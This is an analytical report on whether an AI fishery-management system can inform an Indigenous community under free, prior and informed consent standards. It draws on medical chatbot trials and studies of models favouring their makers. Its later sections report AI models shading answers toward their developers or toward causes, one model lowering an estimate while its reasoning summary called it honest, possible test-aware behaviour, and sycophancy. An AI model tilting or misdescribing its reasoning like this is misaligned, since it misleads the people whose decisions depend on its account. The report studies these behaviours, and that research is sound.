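# Whether an AI system may inform a community about its own likely effects

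## What informed consent asks of the information and its source

A company might want to put an AI system in charge of a river fishery that a people of 2,000 depend on for their living. The system would set the catch limit for each stretch of the river and issue the permits to fish there. If the people are Indigenous, international human rights standards give them a right to free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), not just a right to be heard. FPIC is the right of Indigenous peoples to grant, refuse, condition or withdraw collective agreement to a project affecting their rights, before it starts and with full information.

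Unlike the mines, dams and logging concessions in the familiar cases of FPIC, the fishery system can answer questions about itself. Someone at the assembly could ask what limits it would set in a dry year, or whose permits it would cut first, and get a fluent reply within seconds. A model's description of its own behaviour, abilities or effects is a self-report. Whether a self-report can count towards informed consent depends on what consent requires of any information and of whoever supplies it.

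### A right that belongs to the people as a whole

The best-known statement of the right is Article 32 of the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007). It calls on States to consult Indigenous peoples in good faith to obtain their consent before approving projects that affect their lands or resources. Mondaq's *Developments In State Attribution, Governance, And Indigenous Self-determination In Mining Investment Disputes* (2026) notes that the Declaration is not itself a binding treaty, while the International Labour Organization's Convention 169 of 1989 is binding but few States have ratified it. However, in *Free, prior and informed consent* (2018), a study for the UN Human Rights Council, the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples derived the right from self-determination and freedom from racial discrimination, both of which the main human rights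 treaties already guarantee.

States have the primary duty to put FPIC into practice, as the United Nations (2023) noted in a study for its Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights holds that companies have a responsibility of their own and cannot excuse themselves by pointing to a government that failed to ask for consent. It takes this position in *Orientações sobre o direito dos povos indígenas ao consentimento livre, prévio* (2026), the Portuguese version of guidance it issued in English in June 2026.

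Individual members of a community cannot hold or exercise the right to FPIC. The Expert Mechanism points out that the Declaration's articles on FPIC never refer to individuals, and argues that dividing the right among them would defeat its purpose. FPIC protects things that a people hold together, such as land, water and their own ways of deciding, and holding the rights to these things collectively is a defence against forced assimilation.

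This matters more than usual when the project involves an AI system that can talk to everyone in the community. Suppose the company puts its system on people's phones, and 1,600 of the 2,000 individually tell it that they like the plan. The company has run an opinion poll but doesn't have the community's consent, because the people haven't decided anything through their own institutions. The 1,600 may not even have agreed to the same thing, since each of them had a different conversation.

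A collective decision need not be unanimous. The people choose for themselves how to decide, and the Working Group reports a common principle that the views of those who stand to lose most should carry more weight, even if they are few. In the fishery, these might be a few families at the river mouth, if the new limits would mainly restrict them.

### The four elements

In the Working Group's account of free, prior and informed consent, "free" excludes coercion, intimidation, bribery, manipulation and reprisals for saying no. "Prior" means before anyone makes a decision, grants a permit, signs a contract, carries out a survey or occupies land. "Informed" means the people have complete and accurate information in their own language and in a form they can follow. "Consent" is their collective decision, which may be yes, no, or yes with conditions, and which they may revisit later. The Expert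 Mechanism treats the first three as thresholds, so an explicit yes does not amount to consent if any of them is not met.

The two bodies differ somewhat on when the requirement applies. In 2018 the Expert Mechanism tied it to projects likely to have a significant, direct impact on Indigenous peoples' lives or on their land, territories or resources. Eight years later, the Working Group asked for consent whenever a decision may adversely affect Indigenous rights, however small the harm. The fishery case meets both standards, because setting catch limits for people who live from fishing directly affects what they eat.

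For an AI system, "prior" means earlier than a company may expect. The Expert Mechanism wants Indigenous peoples involved while a project is still being designed, before anyone has fixed the crucial details. One such detail of the fishery system is its aim, which could be the largest total catch over ten years, the steadiest income from permits, or enough fish for every household in the worst month. A company that arrives with a finished system has already chosen the aim. A trial season on the river would also come too late, because the trial would govern who fishes. The company would need the people's agreement to the trial before it could use the trial to inform them about the project.

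The people also need time, and governments do not always grant it. In the Philippines, guidelines from 2012 set no strict deadline for communities to hold their assemblies and then gave them up to two months to build consensus on their conditions. According to Human Rights Watch's *Philippines* (2026), revised guidelines that the national commission approved this year would give them 10 days to hold the assembly and 30 to reach consensus on a large project, and 4 and 7 days on a small one. The Expert Mechanism asks for the time people need to absorb and analyse information and then to go through their own procedures. An AI system that answers any question instantly would shorten little of that, though it could make the new deadlines look reasonable.

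### What a company has to disclose

The Expert Mechanism requires information that is "objective, accurate and clear", and sufficient in quantity and quality. It says the people should learn the nature, size, pace, reversibility and scope of the project, the reasons for it, the areas it affects, the results of social, environmental and cultural impact assessments, the compensation or share of benefits on offer, and all potential harm.

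This list was written for physical projects, but most of it also applies to the fishery. Pace means how often the system may change a limit in mid-season. Scope includes whether the system will only count fish or also record who fished where, and who else may see those records. Reversibility is probably the hardest item. The company can switch the system off in an afternoon, but that does not bring back the old arrangement if the elders who used to divide up the fishing grounds have not done so for eight years.

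The annex to the Working Group's guidance lists what the proponent, the company or authority that wants the project to go ahead, should disclose. The list covers the project's owners, funders, contractors and supply chains; its phases, possible expansion and how it would end; its risks and what might reduce them; and the alternatives, including not doing the project. An AI system's supply chain is easy to overlook. The company that comes to the river may have licensed the underlying model from a developer on another continent and may run it on a third firm's computers, and any of the three could make changes that alter the system's decisions.

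Practice falls well short of this. The Working Group reports that many Indigenous peoples receive only technical documents and information about a project's benefits, with nothing about its risks or adverse effects. It adds that the information is often in a language that is not theirs and often arrives after the authorities have approved the project. It also objects that the information tends to come from companies or their consultants rather than from independent experts. Amnesty International's *Indigenous Peoples, FPIC, Business & Human Rights*, a submission to the Working Group based on several case studies, likewise found that communities received too little information about proposed projects.

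An AI system could plausibly help with some of these failures. It can answer questions about a 300-page technical report aloud and translate into some languages. This helps an assembly that would otherwise face the report alone, but it doesn't address the complaint that the information comes from the company.

### Who may assess the effects

The clearest legal rule about the source comes from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Case of the Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007). Suriname had granted logging and mining concessions on land used by the Saramaka, a tribal people. According to the case summary *Saramaka People v. Suriname*, the Saramaka first heard of the concessions when the companies' employees arrived to start work. The operations polluted water, damaged forest and cut people off from land where they hunted, fished and farmed.

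The Inter-American Court of Human Rights ordered Suriname to secure the Saramaka people's right to effective consultation and, where necessary, their right to give or withhold consent. It also ordered the State to ensure that independent and technically competent entities assess environmental and social impacts before it awards any concession. Suriname asked the Court to explain what such assessments involve. In its 2008 reply, the Court said that one purpose of the assessments is to guarantee the Saramaka's right to know about the projects proposed for their territory, which is why they must be complete before the State grants the concession. The assessors must work under the State's supervision and should consider the cumulative effect of existing and proposed projects. For example, a catch limit that seems harmless on its own may not be harmless downstream of a mine.

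How well the rule works is a separate question. In a later order, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights warned that any new concession on the untitled Saramaka lands without consent and prior assessments would directly contravene its decisions. It also noted that it lacked information on what Suriname was doing to make sure the assessors were independent. The Court returned to the Saramaka standards in *Kaliña and Lokono Peoples v. Suriname* (2015), a case partly about bauxite mining, and found that Surinamese law provided no remedy to protect the peoples' collective property.

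The Working Group's 2026 guidance requires the affected people themselves, and independent experts they choose, to verify the assessments, whereas the Court relies on independent bodies that the State supervises. This difference could decide the outcome in the fishery. If the fisheries ministry favours the AI system because it would save the cost of river wardens, the ministry's supervision offers little reassurance.

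Cordes, Szoke-Burke and Bansal (2019), in *Collaborative and participatory approaches to HRIA*, observe that companies and affected people each tend to find a human rights impact assessment biased or unconvincing if the other side led or commissioned it. So a report by experts the people chose may not persuade the company. But the people are the ones deciding whether to consent, and the assessment exists to inform them.

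### Disclosure by the proponent and checking by others

Under these standards, the proponent must disclose what it knows, because it knows things about the project that nobody else does. But the proponent wants the people to consent, so their consent is informed only if someone without that interest has checked what it told them. The Working Group's closing checklist has separate questions on whether the people received all the relevant information and whether they had access to independent legal, technical and environmental advice. If the answer to either is no, the process has probably not produced valid consent.

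An AI system that the proponent supplies falls under this rule. The company selects the model, writes its standing instructions, and decides which documents it can consult and when to change versions. If the company's chief engineer came to the assembly, everyone would understand that she was speaking for the company, however honest she might be. The company has more control over the system than over her, because she could resign or tell people privately what she had left out of the presentation.

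An AI system has no salary to protect, so it could possibly be franker than a spokesman. People can test whether a given model's answers favour its maker, and the result may be reassuring. The rule applies whatever the result, however, because it doesn't depend on company information being dishonest. Consultants can believe every line of a report and still have worked from the client's brief and data, and the same is true of a system that answers from documents the company has picked.

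The system's description of its own behaviour may not match that behaviour. This answers a better objection, that the system, unlike any spokesman, is the thing under discussion and so seems closer to the facts than anyone else. If independent experts give it the records of the last ten seasons and write down the limits it sets, they have observed its behaviour, and they can repeat the exercise. A fisher who asks it what limits it would set in a drought gets only a claim about its behaviour.

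The system's answers can still be very useful as disclosure, and the company ought to stand behind them. If the system tells the assembly that it will never pass catch records to the tax office, the people should be able to treat that as the company's assurance and write it into the agreement.

### How the source can undermine "free"

Accurate information can still be used to manipulate people. Both UN bodies list manipulation, along with coercion and intimidation, among the things that make a process unfree. Manipulation here means influence that bypasses or exploits people's reasoning instead of informing it. A system might find out which fishers were in debt and steer every conversation with them towards the company's signing payment. Even if everything it said were true, the people's agreement would be defective, and correcting facts would not repair it.

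The conditions for free deliberation also limit where and when the system may be used. The Working Group wants a phase of internal discussion that the people control entirely, without involvement by the company or the State. If the company's representatives must stay out of that phase, it is hard to see why its AI system should remain available in the room or on people's phones. The guidance also rules out surveillance. A company that can read the logs of the system's conversations can learn what worries the people most, and which families are wavering, before negotiations begin. That access would harm the people even if the system were perfectly candid, so they would want the logs out of the company's reach before they ask their first question.

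### Where the rules apply by analogy

These standards grew out of disputes over land and physical projects, and the rules set out here do not address AI. The Saramaka judgments concern logging and mining. The Expert Mechanism was considering extractive industries, relocation, hazardous materials and legislation. The Working Group's examples of what requires consent are land acquisition, resettlement, conservation restrictions, mining, energy and infrastructure.

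The fishery project clearly needs consent. The Working Group extends the consent requirement to any plan, licence or other business activity that may affect Indigenous peoples' human rights, and it names livelihoods and water. That covers a system that decides who may fish, whatever technology it uses. It is harder to show that the system's statements about itself count as information from the proponent. The standards' treatment of the company's consultant is a close parallel, and the reasons behind the rule apply here too, but none of these bodies has ruled on the point. A court might instead treat the system as a technical instrument, like a gauge in the river, and ask only whether it is reliable. Even then, somebody other than the company would have to check it.

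### How a language model answers questions about itself

Unlike the system in the fishery, a consultant can usually say where she got a figure and can go back to check it. The conversational part of such a system is a language model, a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict which piece of text comes next. Further training makes its output helpful and suitable for conversation. To answer a question, the model calculates how likely each possible next word fragment is, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

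The model answers a question about itself by the same process as a question about trout. By default, it does not consult a record of how it behaves. Its answer may still be right, because the training text may have described similar systems correctly, or the company may have put an accurate description in the instructions. The model may also have picked up some information about its own tendencies in training, though how much has to be tested by experiment. If the company has connected it to the permit records, it can look up and report what it decided last season. So when the system tells the assembly that it would close the lower river first in a drought, the sentence could come from its actual decision rules, a textbook on salmon or the company's brochure, and it would read much the same in each case.

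## Deciding which questions the system may answer

An assembly can't tell the source of an answer from its wording, but it can decide in advance which questions to put to the system and what to do with the replies. This is easier if the assembly doesn't treat everything the system says as one kind of evidence. Relaying the ministry's fish survey in the people's language is very different from predicting that the stock will recover in five years, even if the system does both in the same reply.

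### Four roles

In its conveying role, the system passes on information that someone else has already verified. It translates, summarises or answers questions from a fixed file. The community can check its output against the original. For example, someone who reads both languages can compare 30 answers with the passages they came from. A mistake does little harm if somebody catches it before the decision. Omissions are worse, because people are unlikely to look for a paragraph they don't know exists.

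Self-description means that the system states facts about itself, such as which company runs it or how long it stores conversations. These facts are already recorded in contracts, settings and logs, but the community needs the company to give access to these records and a technically competent person to read them. An error can do lasting harm. If the system wrongly says it deletes conversations after a week, people may have told the company about their debts before anyone finds out.

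A forecast covers what the system will do and how that will affect the people. Part of this can be tested in advance, but much of it can't, and people may find out that a forecast was wrong only after years of living under the system. Kim and Routledge (2022), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, adopt a distinction from earlier legal scholars between explanations given before and after a decision. An explanation given beforehand can cover how a system works, but not the reasons for a particular decision it hasn't made yet. They argue that consent to such a system is incomplete unless the company is also ready to explain the system's decisions afterwards. For example, a fisher can learn before the vote that the system takes account of water temperature, but not why it will refuse his cousin a permit in the third season.

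The last role is recommending yes or no. The community can check the facts behind a recommendation but not the weight given to each consideration, which depends on how much its members value, say, steady income compared with the elders' authority over the fishing grounds. If they adopt someone else's priorities without noticing, they lose the decision FPIC is meant to protect.

*Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues, 2026) similarly sorts AI in surgical consent by what it does rather than by the technology. Its five levels are editing text behind the scenes, giving patients fixed information, answering their questions, predicting an individual's risk, and ranking or recommending treatments. A tool that shows an approved leaflet moves up a level when the hospital adds a chatbot limited to that leaflet. It moves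 up again if it reports the patient's own risk of complications, and again if it ranks the treatments. The highest-level function in use determines the safeguards. The scheme comes from a literature review and the reviewers' own discussions, and nobody has validated it independently.

The rule about the highest function is useful for mixed answers. Suppose the system says that the survey counted fewer trout this year, so closing the lower river is sensible. The first part conveys a finding and the second makes a recommendation, so the assembly should treat the whole answer as a recommendation until someone has separated the two. The five levels don't include self-description, though, because a hospital chatbot has little reason to talk about itself.

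### What medicine has tried

The closest existing practice is in medicine, where patients also have to understand a technical proposal from someone ready to carry it out. Some hospitals have let language models do part of the explaining.

Busch, Kaibel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Powered Chatbot for Pre-CT Informed Consent*, ran a fairly pure test of conveying. They randomly assigned 86 patients waiting for a CT scan to a chatbot or a doctor. For each question, the software searched a fixed file of information about the scan and passed the most relevant paragraphs to a language model, which based its answer on them. In a questionnaire, the two groups felt about equally well informed, at 8.8 and 8.9 out of ten, but the chatbot group, who had not yet seen a doctor, had more worries left. They then saw one, as the law required, and the median consultation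 took two minutes instead of three and a quarter.

The questionnaire asked patients how well informed they felt but didn't test what they knew. This matters because people readily agree to things they haven't understood. *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows* (2026) reports an experiment in which 293 people reviewed a privacy policy and took a six-question quiz. In the versions that let them continue whatever their score, 97.3% of those who scored below the 80% pass mark consented.

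*Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies from 2020 to 2025. Eighteen examined models' answers to patients' questions, ten examined consent documents written by models, and only five dealt with the consent process itself. Three randomised trials with ChatGPT had encouraging results. In one, patients who could question the model before coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, understood the risks better than those informed by a doctor in the usual way. In another, doctors rated patients' understanding before a vasectomy at 8.8 for those who had used ChatGPT and 6.7 for the others, and consultations with the ChatGPT group were about three minutes shorter. In the third, patients who used ChatGPT before a knee replacement were less anxious. The reviewers had some concerns about bias in the randomised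 trials, mainly because patients and staff knew who was using the AI.

Patients in these trials had a doctor's help with the chatbot. In the 60-patient knee trial, surgeons interpreted ChatGPT's answers and put them in context, according to *Artificial intelligence fails to outperform orthopaedic surgeons*. In the German study *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, the doctor typed hip patients' questions into ChatGPT during the consultation. The results are therefore better evidence for a doctor using a chatbot than for a chatbot alone.

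A system's errors matter as much as its average performance. In one of the studies that Dababneh and colleagues reviewed, 97% of spinal surgeons found ChatGPT's answers very understandable, but 31% of the answers were too general and 1.3% contained serious medical errors. At that rate, an assembly that asked 300 questions would get about four answers with serious errors, and those answers would probably be as easy to follow as the rest.

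A fixed file reduces invention, but answers can still omit or soften information. The tool in *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* (2025) gave a model the full text of a website's privacy policy and let 22 people ask questions about it. *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way* (2025), a paper from the same project, reports five fabrications, 12 omissions and 12 overly euphemistic statements in the answers. One answer about where a user's data would go said it would be shared mainly within TikTok and with "trusted" recipients.

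Simplifying a text can have the same effect. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Surgical Consent Forms in Non-English Language*, had a model edit Korean consent forms for liver surgery. Koliou and colleagues report that the sentences became shorter and easier to read, but reviewers rated the descriptions of risk lower. In the fishery, "closure of the lower reach for up to four months" could become "a rest for the river". So whoever checks the system's summaries should look for softened bad news as well as false statements.

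In *Is Consent-GPT valid?*, Allen, Rodríguez Hannikainen and colleagues (2025) showed 376 people in the UK the same conversation about gallbladder surgery, but varied whether they said an AI app, a junior doctor or the surgeon had conducted it. Among those told it was the app, 88% agreed at least somewhat that the consent was valid, compared with 96% for the junior doctor and 98% for the surgeon. Satisfaction differed much more, at 60% for the app, 93% for the junior doctor and 97% for the surgeon. Allen and colleagues assume that clinicians remain responsible for judging whether the patient is capable of deciding, is doing so voluntarily and has been given information that meets the legal standard.

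Participants also read that the app would not be involved in performing the operation. In nearly all this research, the model has no part in the treatment it describes, which is why the studies mostly concern conveying information. The model's maker doesn't earn more if the patient has her gallbladder removed, its answers don't depend on knowing anything about itself, and a surgeon who knows the operation can correct it. None of this holds when the fishery system describes its own effects. The medical trials are decent evidence that a model can help people understand a report, but almost no evidence that it can tell people how it will affect them.

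### Three positions on what the system may say

One could exclude the system's statements altogether. An old legal maxim holds that nobody may be judge in their own cause, and here the company supplies both the project and the system that explains it. The system's account could be biased without being false, through what it mentions first or leaves out. This bias would show up only across hundreds of answers, and each person hears perhaps ten. A warning that the system may be biased wouldn't help much, because listeners can't correct for a bias if they don't know its size or which topics it affects. A ban is also simple to follow, whereas a rule that allows some statements would let the company argue about each one. This argument is a reconstruction from the maxim and the UN Working Group's complaint about information from companies and their consultants, neither of which was about AI.

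Alternatively, the community could treat the system as an interested witness, hearing and testing its evidence but never relying on it alone. The maxim bars the parties to a case from judging it, but courts still hear them. Their evidence can be valuable, above all when it goes against their own interest. If the system reports that it can't count fish taken before dawn, the assembly should want to know. Contradictions between the system's answers are also informative, and the community can look for them by asking the same question 50 times.

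Aaronson and Moreno (2026), in *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, come close to this in practice. They asked older and newer chatbots from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek the same five questions, including whether the developer trains on personal data and shares it with others. They then compared the answers with the companies' websites and technical documents. They list as a limitation that chatbots "are not designed to provide verified information about their own systems", but still found the answers worth comparing. For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 presented AI systems as having responsibilities to users, while Gemini 3 assigned the responsibility to developers and organisations. However, they were studying companies and didn't propose a rule for community consent, so that rule is also a reconstruction.

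*Empowering Patient Autonomy* defends broad use in medicine, arguing that language models can support informed consent. They are available at any hour, let people go at their own pace in their preferred language, and can adjust explanations to their questions. They could also make the core information more consistent, since even a single surgeon may vary markedly in which risks he discloses.

The case is arguably stronger on the river. The nearest independent fisheries scientist may be a day's travel away and free for one weekend, whereas a grandmother who would never speak up in the assembly can question the system at eleven at night. Human experts also have their own interests and habits. Menon, Abba Omar and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI*, point out that physicians often try to persuade patients to accept the treatment they recommend, and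 may give a tidy account of a decision they made partly by intuition. If the company gives the system all its technical documentation, the system may also be able to answer questions about its own design that no single employee could. Extending the case from explaining surgery to explaining itself is again a reconstruction, and the medical trials don't support that step.

The shortage of experts is a good argument against excluding the system, at least from conveying information. If nobody else is likely to explain the 300-page report, banning a tool whose output people can check against the report is a poor way to protect them. But the shortage only justifies using some language model, and the community could choose one that the company doesn't control. There is a special reason to use the company's system only when the question is about that system. Even then, its knowledge of its own design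 comes mostly from good documents the company has given it, which the company could give directly to the community's experts.

The fact that human experts also have interests is a weaker argument than it looks. Doctors and fisheries scientists don't all have the same biases, so a second opinion helps, whereas a company's system could bring the same bias into 2,000 conversations. People can also choose their experts, which they can't do with the company's system.

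The case for exclusion includes the overly strong claim that the community cannot detect bias in the system's answers. An individual fisher can't, but experts with a standard set of questions may be able to. Researchers have begun to measure whether models favour their makers and how well they predict their own behaviour. The claim is more plausible for long-range forecasts, because no one has the right answers to check them against.

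The witness position is hard to put into practice because the system can give far more answers than experts can check. If each of the 2,000 people asks ten questions, the system produces 20,000 answers, and an independent expert might check 50. The rule "never rely on it alone" would then have little effect. The assembly could address this by agreeing on a list of questions about the system, having it answer them in public, and counting only the answers that someone has checked. People would lose some of the privacy and convenience that make broad use attractive, but they could keep both for questions about the documents.

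So each position seems right for part of the job. If independent experts have approved the file, the system can be used broadly to convey its contents. The assembly should treat the system as an interested witness when it describes itself or makes forecasts, and should give its forecasts less weight the further they go beyond anything testable. The system should not make recommendations, even if tests showed it to be perfectly impartial, because the people themselves should weigh what they would gain against what they would lose. Koliou and colleagues likewise conclude that current evidence doesn't support letting AI direct the choice of treatment.

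### Eight questions from the river

An assembly could sort its questions before the system answers any of them.

| Question | Role | Check it needs |
|---|---|---|
| What did the ministry's survey find in the lower river? | Conveying | A bilingual reader compares the answer with the survey |
| How could we end the contract? | Conveying | The people's lawyer compares the answer with the draft |
| What data do you keep? | Self-description | An expert reads the contracts and policies of every firm involved, then inspects what their computers store |
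| Who can change your rules in mid-season? | Self-description | An expert examines the contract, the access rights and the record of past changes |
| What limit would you set if the river fell as low as in the last drought? | Forecasting | Experts run the system several times on the records of that season |
| Will the families at the river mouth lose income? | Forecasting | An economist the people choose makes a separate estimate, and the families examine it |
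| Will young people stop learning to read the river? | Forecasting | No test can settle it beforehand; elders, young fishers and communities with similar systems give their views, and the people set a date to look again |
| Which of the three contracts suits us best? | Recommending | None; the people compare the contracts themselves |

A privacy policy may not fully answer even "What data do you keep?", which sounds like the easiest of these questions. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined the policies of six leading developers and found that all six train their systems on users' conversations. The policies often used words such as "may" to describe what the companies did, and they left out some practices. A system's answer could therefore match its developer's policy and still not tell the assembly who keeps what data. The assembly needs an inspection as well as the company's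 written assurance. Even without that assurance, a company can sometimes be held liable for what its system tells people. Aaronson and Moreno mention a British Columbia case in which Air Canada was liable for misinformation from its chatbot.

The drought question belongs with the forecasts, even though it sounds like a request for a fact about the system's rules. Once the experts have run the system on the old records, the system's own answer is useful mainly for comparison with the results. A large gap between the answer and the results would be a reason to distrust the other forecasts.

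The question about young people is the hardest, and quite possibly the most important. A boy may learn where the fish lie because his grandfather has to decide each morning where to set the nets. If their permit is for stretch four, neither of them needs to work it out. A language model can list ways this kind of skill might decline, which may help the assembly think. It can't reliably predict whether the grandfather will keep teaching anyway, so people should be suspicious of a confident answer either way.

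Small changes in wording can move a question to another role. "How could we end the contract?" is about the terms of a clause, while "Would it be hard to leave?" calls for a forecast about money, habits and the company's behaviour. Someone at the assembly has to watch for this, since the system may switch from explaining the contract to forecasting within a single reply. The same person could ask listeners to explain the answer back in their own words, since chatbots are unlikely to do that unprompted. In *Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information*, a study of common cancer operations, only one reply tried to check whether the patient had understood.

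### Small languages and local knowledge

Even the best-checked file is of little use if the system speaks the people's language badly. A language with 2,000 speakers may have only a few hundred written pages for a model to learn from. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of medical chatbots, found that translation quality varied substantially between languages and that professionals still had to review the translations. Dababneh and colleagues include a study in which answers to the same questions differed in quality between English and Spanish, two of the most widely written languages in the world. Answers are likely to be much worse in a language spoken along one river.

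The community is well placed to check how well the system speaks its language. One speaker can listen to an answer and retell it in the national language without seeing the original, and another can compare the two. They might find that the system's word for "quota" means "gift", or that half its vocabulary comes from a larger neighbouring language. If the system fails this check, the community needs a human interpreter. Offering the system only in the national language would shut out elders who speak only their own language and who may know the river best.

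Translation can't supply knowledge that nobody has written down. The fishers may leave the pool below the falls alone after the first rains, or one family may have a claim to a stretch of bank through a marriage three generations ago. Unless such facts are in the training text or the file, the system can't take them into account, and it may fill the gap with what is true of rivers in general. The elders can test for this by asking about things they already know, such as where the trout spawn. If the system makes up an answer when it has no information, they have good reason to discount what it says about the river's future.

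The company may offer to record the elders' knowledge and add it to the file. This would probably improve the answers, but it would also give the company something valuable before the community has decided whether to work with it. The community would therefore have to consent to the recording first.

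## Checking whose interests the system's account serves

A system that speaks the people's language well and works from an approved file may still favour the company without saying anything false. This is partiality, a systematic bias in a model's answers towards its maker, itself or its own adoption. It can arise even if nobody planned it and the model has nothing like a motive.

### How a tilt gets into the answers

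A developer shapes a model by choosing the texts it learns from, the answers that training rewards, and the standing instructions that come before every conversation. Finke and Casper (2026) point out in *Corporate Loyalty* that these choices can favour the company by design or by accident. For example, a developer might include its employees' writing in the training text, and employees may well write more kindly about their employer than outsiders do. Anthropic asks its Claude models, in published guidance, to take care not to harm the company's reputation through their own actions. It also states in the same document that Claude should not privilege Anthropic's interests when helping users, but a model could still learn the caution about reputation too broadly and start playing down bad news about the company.

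The company that runs the river's fishery system adds its own instructions, and a harmless-looking line such as "help people see how the system could benefit them" might be enough to bias the system's account in the company's favor.

Training may also reward a model for pleasing whoever is talking to it, because developers use people's ratings of answers and people tend to like answers that agree with them. A young man who hopes the system will end his family's quarrel over the best pools may get a hopeful answer, while his worried aunt gets a worried one. This bias doesn't favour the company as such, but both relatives could go to the assembly believing that the system had confirmed what they already thought.

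A model's answers may also shift towards outcomes nobody asked it to promote. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. If the bet had no influence, about half the estimates should have landed on the good side. About 90% did with Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and about 58% with GPT-5.6. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 worked its estimate down from 54 million spots to 36 million, below a threshold of 40 million, while the summary of its reasoning kept describing the estimate as honest.

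A tendency to please doesn't seem to explain all of this. When the estimate only decided whether the user or a friend chose the charity, Claude models' estimates favoured the user, but less strongly than they had favoured the good cause. No company gained from any of these estimates. On the river, a similar bias could lead the model to shade its forecasts of the fish stock in favour of conservation, which could work against the company and would harm the fishing families.

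Finke and Casper also raise the more speculative possibility that a model could come to protect its maker's reputation in order to preserve or promote itself. Their experiment can't separate this from the developer's influence. The cause matters to an assembly mainly because it affects the remedy. The company can delete a line from the model's instructions overnight, but it may have to replace the model to remove something learned in training.

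### Twenty-one models on their makers' bad news

Finke and Casper tested whether models go easier on the companies that made them. They took three models from each of seven companies, including the oldest and newest that met their criteria on a service that sells access to many developers' models. They then collected negative news about the same companies from two years of the New York Times and Hacker News, a forum for technology news. One model rated the stories for relevance, controversy and risk to reputation. Finke and Casper added some stories that four experts suggested, and a few more about DeepSeek and Alibaba, which their search had largely missed. The final set had 206 stories.

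The models received each story through 25 prompt templates that read like an ordinary user's questions. Some asked whether the article was accurate or left out something important. Others asked how it reflected on the chief executive, or whether to cancel a subscription, and several told the model to commit to one answer. Another language model, not told which model had written each reply, graded it from 1 to 5 on language, content and completeness. The average of the three grades shows how favourable the reply was to the company in the story.

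A high grade doesn't prove partiality, since some models are kinder about everyone and some scandals are milder than others. The analysis therefore splits each grade into parts:

grade = overall average + model + story + judge + template + θ·χ + error

Here χ is +½ if the story is about the model's own maker and −½ if it isn't. θ is the partiality, which measures how much more favourably a company's models treat stories about that company than stories about other companies, beyond the difference that other models show. Finke and Casper express it on a scale from −1 to +1, where +1 means a model is entirely favourable about its maker and entirely unfavourable about everyone else, and −1 means the opposite.

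| Company | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | +0.148 | +0.135 to +0.161 |
| DeepSeek | +0.082 | +0.065 to +0.099 |
| Anthropic | +0.047 | +0.031 to +0.064 |
| OpenAI | +0.036 | +0.023 to +0.048 |
| Alibaba | +0.004 | −0.015 to +0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to +0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to +0.002 |

For the first four companies, a tilt this large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 times, even after accounting for the seven tests. Finke and Casper found no evidence of a tilt for Alibaba, Meta or Google. They had registered their method in advance, which makes it less likely that they found the pattern by trying one analysis after another.

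On the five-point grading scale, the effect is about 0.6 points for xAI and about 0.14 for OpenAI. Nobody would notice the OpenAI effect in conversation. But Finke and Casper argue that the figures understate the problem, because a usable model could never get near +1.

Part of the tilt may come from the models doubting the evidence. A keyword search suggested that Anthropic's models questioned whether the story was genuine in 22% of their answers about Anthropic and 9% of those about other companies. If the fishery system did the same, it might ask for better sources whenever someone mentioned a failure at another of the company's rivers. The tilt doesn't seem to come from the judges, which showed no partiality, or from differences in how recent the models' training data were.

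At all four companies whose models showed a tilt, the newest and most capable model had the smallest one. Developers may be fixing the problem. Newer models may also be better at recognising a test and behave differently during one, which the experiment can't rule out.

### Where the tilt depends on the question and the product

In a few experiments, Betley and colleagues asked questions whose answers should not depend on which company was named. In one, a user considering an investment in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no such difference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. Some models may have taken this as a question about the particular company, but the results were similar when the name appeared only as a tag on a tweet about the future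 of AI.

The test about a job offer comes closer to what might happen at an assembly. The user had an interesting job at one company and a better-paid, duller offer from another, and asked only for research on how much interesting work matters. Claude Fable 5 cited a well-known paper on reshaping a dull job in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, and in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. It also summarised the paper as more supportive of leaving when the offer came from Anthropic. The paper exists and both summaries were defensible, so a user who checked the references would have found nothing wrong.

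These tests show that results for one kind of question may not carry over to another. OpenAI's models had a slight tilt on news stories and none on the bubble, the tweet or the job offer. When OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had to pick the best of several answers, it preferred those labelled as an OpenAI model's on one set of questions but not on another. The results don't rank the companies fairly, because Betley and colleagues tried out most of the tests on Claude first and the tilts were often small.

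A model can also behave differently in different products. In *Relative Bias*, Arbabi and Kerschbaum (2025) asked Meta's public chatbot, the openly available version of the same model, Llama 4, and several other companies' models about topics sensitive for Meta. A judge model scored the answers from 1 for neutral and direct to 10 for complete censorship or disinformation. The chatbot averaged 5.22 and the comparison models 3.11. A second judge model's scores were lower but showed a similar gap. The open version of Llama 4 didn't differ significantly from the others.

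This makes Finke and Casper's finding about Meta less reassuring, because they tested Meta's open models, including Llama 4, and not the chatbot that most people use. Arbabi and Kerschbaum attribute the difference between the two to what Meta did to the chatbot afterwards, though they couldn't inspect its instructions. They found the same pattern with DeepSeek R1, which was far more evasive about China on DeepSeek's own website than when Amazon hosted it. So the experts have to test the version of the fishery system that people on the river would talk to, because a clean result for the underlying model wouldn't be enough.

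### From favouring a company to misleading a community

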